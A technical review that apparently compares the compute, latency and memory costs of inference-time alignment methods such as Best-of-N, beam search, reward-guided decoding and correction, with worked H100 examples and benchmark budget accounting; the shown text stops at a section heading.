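# Counting the cost of inference-time alignment in FLOPs, latency and memory

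## The methods and how a language model uses hardware

Inference-time alignment is a group of techniques that improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. "Alignment" here means bringing the answers closer to what people want from them, which researchers often break down into helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The usual route is more training: developers collect human judgements about answers and adjust the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it writes. Inference-time methods leave the weights alone. They spend extra computation each time someone sends a request, for example by generating several answers and showing the user only the best one. (Inference is the running of a finished model, as opposed to its training.)

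A developer trains a model once, but an inference-time method adds computation to every request, so the amount it adds largely determines whether the method is practical. That amount is hard to state because two methods can generate the same number of answers with the same model and still occupy a graphics processor (GPU) for very different lengths of time. A GPU handles some kinds of language-model work far more efficiently than others.

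### Four families of methods

Most of these methods rely on a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score for quality or safety. It is usually a language model whose final layer outputs one number instead of the probabilities of possible next tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit these models read and write.) Developers typically train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) divides reward-based methods into those that use the score after the response is complete and those that use it at every token while the generator is still writing.

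In Best-of-N, the generator, the model whose answers need improving, independently writes N responses to the same prompt. Once the responses are complete, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) states the algorithm in three lines, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes it as widely used.

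Beam search scores partial responses, so it needs a process reward model, which can score a response step by step. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the generator writes N candidate first steps, the process reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best N/M. The generator then writes M possible next steps for each one kept, which brings the count back to N. With N = 16 and M = 4, each round keeps four partial responses and discards twelve. Generation and scoring alternate until the responses are complete. A step may be a line of reasoning or a block of tokens, as in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025).

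Token-by-token reward guidance uses the same alternation, but at every token. In *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), the generator produces the k most likely next tokens. The reward model then scores the text so far with each of those tokens appended, which takes k evaluations per output token. The procedure adds the reward, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the generator's score for each token, selects one, appends it and repeats. For a 500-token response, the two models alternate 500 times.

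A correction pipeline revises a finished draft. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to make the corrections. The generator writes a full answer, then the corrector reads the question and answer together and writes a new version, copying the sound parts and changing the rest. One model can also do both jobs by criticising its own draft and then revising it, sometimes over several rounds. In *Stream Aligner* (2025), the corrector goes over one sentence at a time, and the generator continues from the corrected text.

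### How a transformer serves a request

Generators, reward models and correctors are nearly all transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies every token's internal representation by large weight matrices and performs attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into that representation.

The examples below assume that the generator, the reward model and the corrector each have 8 billion parameters (weights) and the shape of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, each model takes up 16 GB. The prompt has 1,000 tokens, each response has 500, and N is 16. The hardware is an H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia that can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory. The examples also assume that it performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic) per second, about half its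 advertised peak. The timings are idealised because they ignore all the overheads of real software.

When the request arrives, the model already has all 1,000 tokens of the prompt, so it can process them together in one pass. This pass, called prefill, produces the probabilities for the first new token. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) compare prefill to training, where a model also processes all the tokens of a text at once.

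Decode is the phase in which the model generates the response. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the model must finish a pass through all its layers and choose a token before it can start the next pass. A response of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, and an ordinary transformer can't run them in parallel, even with more hardware.

A reward model that scores a finished response uses only prefill, because it processes the prompt and response and outputs a score without generating text. A corrector processes the prompt and the draft in a prefill pass, then decodes the new version token by token.

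The KV cache makes decode much faster. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. The model uses the key to compute how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds the information they take from it. Tokens attend only to what came before, so the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, and the model can store them. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, first describes decode without a cache, where the model processes the entire text again for every token it adds. With the cache, each decode pass processes one new token and reads the stored keys and values of the earlier ones.

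*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the cache to a private notebook in which the model writes one entry per token and rereads every entry at each decode step. For a model shaped like Llama 3 8B, each entry takes about 0.13 MB (Singh, 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*), so a sequence of 1,500 tokens, including prompt and response, ends with a cache of about 0.2 GB. Search methods can also branch from the cache. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), each candidate step starts from its own copy of the running cache, and the search continues from the updated cache without rereading the whole text.

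### Why decode waits for memory

A GPU does its arithmetic on one chip and keeps the model's weights in separate memory chips beside it. The main chip's own storage is far too small to hold the 16 GB of weights, so every pass through the model has to transfer all of them from memory, whether it handles one token or a thousand. The transfer and the arithmetic overlap, so the slower of the two determines how long the pass takes. Work is called memory-bound when the transfer is slower and compute-bound when the arithmetic is slower.

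In one decode step for one sequence, moving the 16 GB of weights at 3.35 terabytes per second takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion FLOPs, which takes the H100 about 0.03 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for more than 99% of the step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the GPU loads all the weights, uses them once for a single token, and must load them again for the next.

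Prefill moves the same 16 GB but uses each weight for all 1,000 tokens of the prompt. The arithmetic grows a thousandfold, to 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs, and takes 32 milliseconds. The transfer still takes 4.8 milliseconds, so arithmetic is now the bottleneck.

Decode can also use one weight transfer for many tokens by batching, which means advancing several sequences by one token each in the same pass. The sequences may be candidate answers to one prompt or requests from unrelated users, since all of them use the same weights. Sixteen sequences need sixteen times the arithmetic of one, but this still takes only half a millisecond. It happens during the weight transfer, which even one sequence requires, so it doesn't lengthen the pass.

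| Work in one pass | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 sequence | 4.8 ms | 0.03 ms | Memory |
| Decode, 16 sequences | 4.8 ms | 0.5 ms | Memory |
| Decode, 150 sequences | 4.8 ms | 4.8 ms | Both about equally |
| Prefill, one prompt of 1,000 tokens | 4.8 ms | 32 ms | Arithmetic |

The balance point depends on the chip and on the speed assumed for it. Singh puts the balance point near 295 sequences for the H100, using the advertised peak of 989.5 trillion FLOPs per second, about twice the usable rate used for the table. How To Scale Your Model gives 240 for one of Google's TPU chips. Sixteen candidates are far below any of these figures, so generating them together takes little more time per step than generating one.

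The same unused capacity exists on much smaller hardware. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone processor whose matrix unit works on blocks of 32 rows by 32 columns. Ordinary decode puts useful data in one row and leaves the other 31 empty. Hao and colleagues propose filling the empty rows with the parallel candidates of best-of-N or beam search.

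Batching helps attention much less, because sequences share the weights but each has its own KV cache. The amount of cache to read grows in proportion to the batch size, or more slowly if candidates share one stored copy of their prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the attention step performs about four FLOPs for each byte of cache it reads, while the H100 would need around 150 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Adding separate sequences to the batch doesn't change that ratio, so attention during decode remains memory-bound. This hardly matters for short texts, since sixteen full caches take up about 3 GB and the weights take up 16 GB. For very long texts, the caches can take up more memory than the weights.

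The caches also take up memory, which often limits the batch size before arithmetic does. *PipeMax* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. A batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each would need about 133 GB for the caches alone, more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100.

Sequences in a batch rarely finish together, so busy servers use continuous batching, in which a new request takes the slot of a finished response immediately. If the new request has a long prompt, its prefill can stall the responses already in progress. Operators who want steady output therefore often run prefill on one set of machines and decode on another, and send the finished KV cache over the network from the first to the second.

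### Five quantities for one request

A request can be measured in FLOPs, latency and memory, and a change that lowers one can raise another. FLOPs measure the total arithmetic. (Hardware makers write FLOPS, with a capital S, for operations per second, and the two are often confused.) Batching doesn't change the total arithmetic, so sixteen responses of a given length take the same amount whether the model generates them together or one after another.

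Memory capacity limits how much data the GPU can hold at one moment. A single response requires 16 GB for the generator's weights plus a small cache, and another 16 GB if the reward model stays loaded on the same GPU. Memory traffic is the total data moved during the request. The generator reads its 16 GB of weights at each decode step, so 500 steps move about 8 terabytes from memory to the chip. Generating sixteen responses in one batch moves the same 8 terabytes of weights, because all sixteen use each read.

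Latency is the time from a user's request to the finished response. Ma and Patterson distinguish it from the time to first token, which matters to someone watching the text appear. With an ordinary chatbot, the first token can arrive long before the last. Under best-of-N, the first and last tokens appear at nearly the same time, because the user can't see any text until the generator has finished all the candidates and the reward model has scored them.

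Throughput is the number of requests or tokens that a server completes per second. Processing more sequences at once can raise throughput, but it also increases latency. How To Scale Your Model gives theoretical figures for a 13-billion-parameter model with a compact cache on eight TPU chips. With one sequence at a time, each step takes 4.17 milliseconds and the server produces 240 tokens per second. With 64 sequences, each step takes 17.04 milliseconds and the server produces about 3,757 tokens per second in total. Each user waits about four times as long for a token, while the operator gets nearly sixteen times the output from the same chips. Whether latency or throughput is the more relevant measure therefore depends on whether the comparison is for the user or the operator.

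### Sixteen answers at once, or one after another

Suppose one method generates 16 answers in parallel, and another generates one answer and revises it until there are 16 versions. At 500 tokens per answer, both generate 8,000 tokens. Research papers often treat such methods as equal because both use 16 samples. For instance, Snell and colleagues treat N sequential revisions and N parallel attempts as an even comparison.

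An otherwise idle H100 generates the sixteen parallel answers as one batch, in 500 decode steps that each add a token to every answer. With sequential revision, each version must wait for the previous one, so the model takes 8,000 steps and adds only one token in each. The GPU therefore reads the model's weights from memory 8,000 times instead of 500, which moves 128 terabytes of data instead of 8. Revision needs to keep only one cache at a time, while the parallel method keeps sixteen. That one cache is longer, though, because earlier versions stay in context while the model writes the next (Snell and colleagues keep up to four of them), and the extra text adds some attention computation at every step.

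The difference in memory traffic is smaller on a busy server, because other users' requests can fill the places in the batch that a lone revision leaves empty, and each read of the weights then serves them all. But a user who asks for sixteen revisions still waits through 8,000 decode steps, compared with 500 steps and a round of scoring for sixteen parallel answers. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026), whose method passes lessons from one round of sampling to the next, acknowledges this delay as a real trade-off of working in sequence.

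## Choosing what to count and what to charge

Sixteen parallel answers and sixteen successive revisions use the same number of samples, but the revisions take much longer. Sample count and latency are both correct measures, and the choice between them depends on the decision to be made.

| Question | Unit | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How long does a user wait? | Seconds, on stated hardware at a stated load | How much of the hardware the request occupies |
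| How many requests can a server handle? | Requests per second at full load | How long any one user waits |
| Does the job fit in memory? | Gigabytes at the peak | Time and money |
| What is the bill? | Dollars, at dated prices | What the provider's hardware did |
| How much arithmetic does the method need? | FLOPs | Memory traffic, and the order of the work |
| How does quality grow with more draws from one model? | Samples | Any difference in cost between one draw and another |

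Converting one unit into another requires assumptions about hardware, batching, utilisation and prices, as Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a review of how researchers compare AI systems under a budget.

### The case for counting samples

Counting samples lets theorists prove results that hold for any model architecture and any machine. Huang and colleagues treat the generator and the reward model as black boxes and measure an algorithm's computation by N, the number of responses it draws to a prompt. For each response, the algorithm receives the reward model's score and the probability that the generator would produce it. Optimisation theorists similarly count how often an algorithm must evaluate a function, regardless of how long each evaluation takes.

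This restriction also lets theorists prove limits on every possible algorithm, which a timing on one GPU can't do. Huang and colleagues compare an algorithm's answers with those of a hypothetical better model, and show that in the worst case the algorithm falls short by at least ¼√(Cε²). Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error, and C is large when the generator rarely writes the answers that the better model favours. If C is 16 and ε² is 0.01, with rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.1 however many samples the algorithm draws.

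Sriraman and Block also measure efficiency by N, partly because serving software such as vLLM can draw and score many samples in parallel. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a similar count in its experiments, "effective N", which is the average factor by which repeated calls to the generator multiply the computation. On a small test problem, rejection sampling, which draws until a sample passes an acceptance test, had an effective N of 69. The new method produced closely matching samples with an effective N of 5.5. Both methods call the same model, so the ratio of these numbers reasonably measures the generation saved.

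The most detailed defence of counting evaluations equally comes from image generation. In *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) counted one unit for each token the generator samples and one for each call to a scorer. When they timed the components, six of their eight scorers took between 21 and 59 milliseconds per image, and the slowest, which locates individual objects, took 181. They argue that this scoring time is negligible compared with the rest of the work, so one unit per evaluation is a fair measure that doesn't depend on the hardware.

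Gao and colleagues' count also omits detokenising, the step that turns image tokens into a picture, which most of these scorers need as input. By their formula, best-of-50 with 256 tokens per image comes to 12,850 units and needs 50 pictures. A beam search with five beams, ten candidates per beam and 32 scoring rounds comes to only 2,880 units but needs 1,600 pictures. As Gao and colleagues added scoring rounds, detokenising became the largest part of the running time. They attribute this to their slow, multi-step detokeniser and note that a faster one would shorten the running time without changing the count.

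With language models, the same convention can greatly undercount the arithmetic used for scoring. It would give the running example 8,000 units for generation and 16 for scoring, but a reward model as large as the generator processes 1,500 tokens to produce one score, which takes roughly 1,500 times the arithmetic of generating one token.

### When a sample count is enough

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the cost of k candidates as k(C<sub>p</sub> + C<sub>v</sub>) + C<sub>o</sub>, where C<sub>p</sub> is the cost of generating one candidate, C<sub>v</sub> is the cost of checking it, and C<sub>o</sub> is the cost of coordinating the whole procedure. If generating and checking a candidate costs the same in two methods, and coordination costs little, the ratio of their total costs equals the ratio of their sample counts. In practice, this means that both methods use the same generator,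 produce responses of similar length and score each response in the same way. Where lengths vary or the scorer works in batches, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* replaces the formula's terms with measured costs.

Best-of-16 and best-of-8 with the same two models meet these conditions, and best-of-16 needs about twice the arithmetic. It doesn't take twice as long, though, because an otherwise idle GPU generates sixteen answers in little more time than eight. Beam search and revision don't meet the conditions, because they score different amounts of text or do the work in a different order.

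A sample count can also look small because part of the work falls under a separate budget. *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (2025) uses Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite the user's prompt, selects K of the rewritten prompts and sends them to the same model for responses. It plots results against K, which can be as low as 1, but each run also uses 128 completions to rewrite the prompt. All the methods in the study receive those 128 completions, so they remain comparable with one another. Comparing the K = 1 result with a single ordinary answer, however, would leave out 128 of the 129 calls.

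### FLOPs, seconds and dollars

A researcher can work out FLOPs from a model's size and the number of tokens, without access to a particular machine. FLOPs also account for differences in model size, which a sample count can't do. *CoBa* (2026) approximates FLOPs by multiplying the tokens each model handles by its parameters in billions, so a token counts 1.75 times as much in a 14-billion-parameter model as in an 8-billion-parameter one.

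FLOPs don't include memory access or show which steps can run in parallel. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) pointed this out in *The Efficiency Misnomer* and found that different efficiency measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The Universal Transformer compares well by number of parameters but poorly by FLOPs, because it reuses one set of weights at every layer. The Switch Transformer has many parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so it compares well by FLOPs and poorly by number of parameters.

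Latency in seconds comes closest to what a user experiences, and measuring it can also change how methods rank. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They either let it reason for longer, from 1,024 up to 8,192 tokens, or took a majority vote over several answers of fixed length. Longer reasoning used tokens more efficiently, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. Timings depend on the chip, the software and even, as Dehghani and colleagues note, the programmer's skill, so a figure in seconds is hard to interpret without a description of the system that produced it.

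Measuring cost in dollars combines reading, writing and judging in one figure, and it works for commercial models whose size is secret. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) compares methods a model can use to choose among 128 of its own answers, and caps each method at the price of scoring every answer separately three times. Scoring four answers per call takes 32 calls per round instead of 128, so each answer gets more evaluations for the same money. A cap on the number of calls would have counted a long call with four answers the same as a short call with one.

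Prices can change while the computation stays the same. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a low-priced model, write three answers to each mathematics problem and choose one. It solved 52 of 60 problems at 17.6 cents each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 in a single attempt at 10.3 cents. But DeepSeek charges about half as much at off-peak times, when the same work by Flash would cost about 8.8 cents, less than Opus.

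### What to charge to each request

In any unit, the total should cover all the work that a request causes, including work that contributes nothing to the final answer. For the running example, the main charges are:

| Charge | Amount in the running example |
|---|---|
| Discarded candidates | 15 of the 16 answers, or 7,500 tokens that the user never sees |
| Scoring | 16 texts of 1,500 tokens, or 24,000 tokens for the reward model to read |
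| Repeated prompt reading | 15,000 of those 24,000 tokens, because the reward model reads the same prompt 16 times |
| Selection calls, if a language model picks the winner | About 9,000 tokens to read the prompt and all 16 answers once, plus any reasoning it writes |
| Failed stages | Everything a call used before it failed |
| Preparation | Any calls that rewrite the prompt or estimate its difficulty |

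Scoring only a few candidates still leaves the compute used to generate all of them. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026), which studies models that generate video, gives the total compute as G·C<sub>gen</sub> + V·C<sub>ver</sub> for G generated and V scored candidates. Generation accounts for most of that total, so reducing V saves little. Scoring takes a larger share in the running example, where scoring four answers instead of sixteen would reduce the reward model's input by 18,000 tokens.

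*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) recommends comparing methods on the tokens and time they actually use, including verifier calls. It also recommends comparing them with the same model given a larger budget for its first attempt, because this simpler setup was the most important baseline in its experiments.

### SELF-POT and the cost of selection

Yang and colleagues designed the SELF-POT benchmark, which charges for every model call. It has 350 tasks: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 tasks in a computer terminal. Five low-priced models attempted them, with Opus 5.5 as the stronger reference.

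The budget rule starts from B, the number of output tokens allowed for a single answer. B is 131,072 for mathematics and programming and 393,216 for the other two kinds of task. A method with multiplier m may use at most mB output tokens across all its calls, including reasoning, selection and criticism. On mathematics and programming, the methods divide the budget as follows:

| Method | Use of the budget |
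|---|---|
| Direct | One answer, up to B |
| Parallel@2 | Two answers, up to B each; a rule that needs no model picks one |
| Parallel@4 | Three answers, up to B each; the same model reads them and picks one, up to B |
| Revise@4 | One answer, up to B; a critique, up to B; a revision, up to 2B |

The number in each name is therefore a budget multiplier. A best-of-4 method that leaves selection out of the budget would have four candidates, while Parallel@4 has three because its budget includes the judge.

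A method's actual use can be quite different from the limit the rule sets. On programming, Parallel@4 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 5.8 times as much as a single answer despite the fourfold cap, because the single answer used only a small part of its allowance. The selection stage alone used nearly as much as writing three more programs.

Yang and colleagues also examined eleven earlier studies of test-time computation. Seven used a model as a judge, and only two of the seven counted the judge's calls in the same budget as generation.

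Their programming results show how much the handling of failed stages can matter. Across five models and 100 problems, single answers were correct in 419 of 500 cases. Parallel@4 was correct in 376, which is 8.6 percentage points lower, although at least one of its candidates was correct in 457 cases. The judge often failed to return a usable choice, and the procedure then submitted nothing.

Yang and colleagues reran the selection on the saved programs, this time submitting the first non-empty program whenever the judge gave no usable choice. This raised the total to 437 and turned the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6. The cost stayed the same because it still included the failed calls. They did this analysis after the main experiment, and each model ran each method only once per problem, so the size of the gain is less certain than the cause of the original loss.

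A rule without a judge did better still. It ran each program on the examples in the problem statement and submitted the one that passed the most. It got 453 correct and cut the API bill by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. The 3,959 test runs took about 55 minutes of processor time, which Yang and colleagues report separately from the dollar figures. The judge looked better on mathematics, where there are no examples to run. Yang and colleagues had complete records for 292 of the 300 cases (five models on 60 problems). With the same fallback, the judge picked a correct answer in 186 of them, against 182 for a majority vote. That difference is too small to show which method is more accurate, and voting cost 12% to 21% less.

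Failures can also make a method look cheap. On the app workflows, Parallel@2 has a model draft two plans, choose one and carry it out. With MiniMax M2.5, the cost per task fell from 9.4 cents to 0.1 cents, but 159 of the 160 runs failed at a planning or selection stage, and accuracy fell from 11.9% to 0.6%.

### Costs paid once

A developer must train a reward model before using it to score anything. Emadi includes such development costs in the system's total, along with later updates and the running cost of every request. In one of his invented examples, one system costs 5,000 units to develop and 0.04 per request, while another costs 1,600 and 0.09. The first system becomes cheaper overall after 68,000 requests.

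Emadi uses this approach to audit the 2025 conference edition of the study by Snell and colleagues. They reported that choosing a search strategy to suit each question's difficulty could match best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. To estimate difficulty, they generated 2,048 answers per question, and they stated that they left this work out of their count. A deployed system would have to repeat it for every new question, so it isn't one-time preparation. The largest search budget in the study was 256 samples. Reducing 256 samples to 64 saves 192, less than a tenth of the number used for the estimate. A net saving would therefore require a way to judge difficulty with far less computation.

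The other omission is a true one-time cost. Snell and colleagues trained a process reward model, a second reward model for finished answers and a model that revises answers, but the study doesn't itemise the computation this took. A busy service could spread that computation over many requests, but a small one might never save enough to make up for it. Under Emadi's test for missing costs, the ranking reverses if the omitted costs of the method with the lower reported cost exceed the other method's by more than the reported saving.

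Snell and colleagues use a budget of samples in their search experiments and FLOPs in their comparison of model sizes. Two descriptions of whether they counted the compute used for scoring can therefore both be right, though they appear to disagree. In SELF-POT's table, Yang and colleagues list the study among those that didn't count it. Emadi notes in an audit that the study doubled the inference FLOPs to cover the verifier when it compared a small model with one 14 times larger.

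### The running example in full

The later calculations use the following configuration:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Generator, reward model and corrector | 8 billion parameters and 16 GB each, with separate weights |
| Shape of each model | 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token between layers |
| Attention | 32 heads, which share 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers each |
| KV cache | 131,072 bytes per token |
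| Prompt and response | 1,000 and 500 tokens |
| Sample budget | N = 16 |
| Hardware | One H100 with 80 GB of memory, 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth and 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> usable FLOPs per second |

Heads are units that perform attention in parallel within a layer. The cache size is 32 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (for the key and the value) × 2 bytes. The three models together take up 48 GB, leaving at most 32 GB for caches and working space.

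The calculations assume that every response has exactly 500 tokens and that no stage fails. The generator reads the prompt once for all its candidates. The reward model reads the prompt again with each candidate, except in calculations where that work is shared. The corrector reads the prompt and one draft, 1,500 tokens in total, and writes a new 500-token response. The figures for each request exclude training.

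## Counting the FLOPs of generation and scoring

A method's FLOPs can be estimated closely from the number of parameters each model uses per token and the number of tokens it processes. In the running example, best-of-16 takes 12 to 32 times the FLOPs of one ordinary response, depending on whether each model processes the prompt once or 16 times.

### Two FLOPs per parameter

Nearly all of a transformer's parameters are entries in weight matrices, and each entry is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, so applying it to one token takes about 33.6 million FLOPs. Across the whole model this comes to 2P FLOPs per token, where P is the number of parameters in use, and 2PT for T tokens. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) use this estimate in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* and credit it to a 2020 paper on scaling laws by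 Kaplan and colleagues.

P counts active parameters, those used to process a given token. In a dense model, all parameters are active. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few, so P is smaller than the model's full size. The generator, reward model and corrector in the running example are all dense, so each uses 16 billion FLOPs per token.

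A token costs the same whether the model reads it or writes it, because it passes through the same matrices either way. Prefill is much faster than decode per token, but the arithmetic is equal. Tokens processed are therefore a convenient unit for comparing models of the same size. One response in the running example takes 1,500 tokens, 1,000 to read and 500 to write, which comes to 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs. (Strictly it takes 1,499, since the model never has to process the last token it writes.)

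### When attention matters

The 2P estimate leaves out attention's work on earlier tokens, which uses stored keys and values instead of weights. In each layer, comparing a new token with one earlier token takes d multiplications and about as many additions, where d is the number of values that represent a token between layers. Collecting information from the earlier token takes the same amount again, for a total of 4d FLOPs per earlier token in each layer. Llama 3 8B has d = 4,096 and 32 layers, so it performs 524,288 FLOPs for every earlier token. Its heads share keys and values in groups, which shrinks the cache but doesn't change the FLOP count, because each of the 32 heads still makes its own comparisons.

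| Tokens before the new one | Attention FLOPs for the new token | Compared with 16 billion for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.8 billion | 5% |
| 8,000 | 4.2 billion | 26% |
| 30,500 | 16 billion | 100% |
| 128,000 | 67 billion | 420% |

A token in the running example has about 750 others before it on average, so attention adds only 2.5% to the FLOPs for the whole response, and the calculations below ignore it. Ignoring it would be a serious mistake for a model that reasons at great length or reads long documents. Over a sequence of about 61,000 tokens, attention takes as many FLOPs as the weights do, so the 2P estimate captures only half the total.

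### The layer-by-layer count

*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan et al., 2025) counts the FLOPs of each part of the model separately. In its formula, d is again the width of a token's representation, and m is the larger width inside the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token on its own. V is the size of the vocabulary, the set of tokens the model can write. The model reads T<sub>in</sub> tokens and writes T<sub>out</sub>.

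| Part of the model | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Weight matrices, per token in each layer | 8d<sup>2</sup> + 4dm |
| Attention during prefill, in each layer | 4d × T<sub>in</sub>(T<sub>in</sub> + 1)/2 |
| Attention during decode, in each layer | 4d × (T<sub>in</sub>T<sub>out</sub> + T<sub>out</sub>(T<sub>out</sub> − 1)/2) |
| Output layer, for the whole response | 2dVT<sub>out</sub> |

The 8d<sup>2</sup> term covers the four square matrices in attention, and the 4dm term covers the two matrices in the feed-forward block, both at two FLOPs per matrix entry. The attention rows multiply 4d by the number of token pairs the model compares. The output layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary each time the model generates a token. A reward model produces a single number, so Montgomery and colleagues set both V and T<sub>out</sub> to 1 for it.

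Llama 3 8B differs from this formula in two ways. Its key and value matrices are a quarter of the full size, which reduces 8d<sup>2</sup> to 5d<sup>2</sup>. Its feed-forward block has three matrices, which raises 4dm to 6dm. With m = 14,336, each layer performs 436 million FLOPs per token, while the formula as printed gives 369 million, or 15% too few. Anyone who applies the formula to a recent model should check both terms against that model's architecture.

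With these corrections and a vocabulary of 128,256, one response takes 2.09 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs in the weight matrices, 0.06 × 10<sup>13</sup> in attention and 0.05 × 10<sup>13</sup> in the output layer. The total is 2.2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, so the quick estimate of 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> is about 9% too high. It is too high because it counts FLOPs for half a billion parameters in the table that converts tokens to numbers, where the model only looks up a row. It also counts the output layer for every prompt token, although that layer is necessary only for generating tokens.

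A reward model of the same shape needs 2.15 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs to process the same 1,500 tokens, which is within 3% of the number needed to generate the response. The longer formula therefore barely changes the ratios between methods, and the quick estimate is accurate enough for calculating them.

### Best-of-16 in tokens

The generator processes the 1,000-token prompt once and generates sixteen 500-token responses, for a total of 1,000 + 16 × 500 = 9,000 tokens. This takes only six times the arithmetic of generating one response, which involves 1,500 tokens, because all sixteen responses share one pass over the prompt. The FLOPs needed for scoring depend on whether the reward model also processes the prompt only once.

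| Models that read the prompt only once | Generator | Reward model | Total tokens | FLOPs | Compared with one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 12 times |
| Generator only | 9,000 | 24,000 | 33,000 | 5.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 22 times |
| Neither | 24,000 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 7.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 32 times |

All three rows describe the same algorithm and, apart from rounding differences, give the same scores and the same winner. They differ in whether the software reuses the stored keys and values of a shared prefix.

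In the middle row, the reward model accounts for 73% of the FLOPs. For each additional candidate, the generator processes 500 more tokens and the reward model processes 1,500, so scoring a response takes three times the FLOPs of generating it. Snell and colleagues accounted for their verifier by doubling the inference FLOPs. That factor is exactly right for the top row, but the middle row requires a factor of 3.7.

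A reward model with 1 billion parameters performs an eighth of the arithmetic per token that an 8-billion-parameter model does, so its 9,000 tokens in the top row count as 1,125. The total falls to 10,125, or about 6.8 times one response. If the small model processes the prompt again for every candidate, the total is 12,000, or 8 times one response, so sharing the prompt matters much less than it does with a larger scorer.

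Some applications also need far fewer candidates. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) found that watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer adds to a model's text so that software can later identify it, made some models less safe and others too quick to refuse harmless requests. Choosing the best of two to four responses with a reward model largely restored the original behaviour. In the running example, with the reward model rereading the prompt, two candidates would take 5,000 tokens, 3.3 times as many as one response, and four would take 9,000, or 6 times as many.

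### Scorers that read and scorers that write

The reward model in the running example is a discriminative verifier, which returns a number after one reading pass. A generative verifier reads the same text but writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Suppose it also has 8 billion parameters and writes 1,000 tokens about each response. Each check then takes 2,500 tokens, and sixteen checks take 40,000. Adding the 9,000 tokens for generation brings the total to 49,000, or about 33 times one response. Developers often average several checks of each answer, which multiplies the number of tokens the verifier writes.

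Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether this extra work is worth paying for. Their alternative was a majority vote, which generates many solutions to a problem and returns the most common final answer without any scorer. They measured compute as

C = S(1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The unit is the cost of writing one solution. For their trained verifier λ was 2, so one solution with 32 checks costs 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units, as much as 65 solutions for a vote.

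One experiment used Llama 3.1 8B to solve 128 competition mathematics problems and a further-trained version of it to verify the solutions. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, which looks very efficient if only solutions are counted. By the formula, however, each checked solution takes 65 units of compute, so the verifier used about 16 times as much compute in total. Across all the numbers of checks tested, the verifier needed at least 8 times the compute to match majority voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

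The vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and the verifier became useful only after that point. The verifier helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% over the vote. Singhi and colleagues also fitted curves to show how the best numbers of solutions and checks grow with the budget. The exponent for solutions was 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for checks, so the number of solutions should grow faster.

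Their formula counts only the tokens a model writes, leaving out those it reads in the problem and the solution. In the example above, it would count 1,000 tokens for a check that processes 2,500. Including the tokens read would raise the verifier's compute and strengthen the case for voting. The formula would be misleading for a discriminative verifier, which only reads and so would appear to use no compute.

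### The two kinds of verifier in FLOPs and seconds

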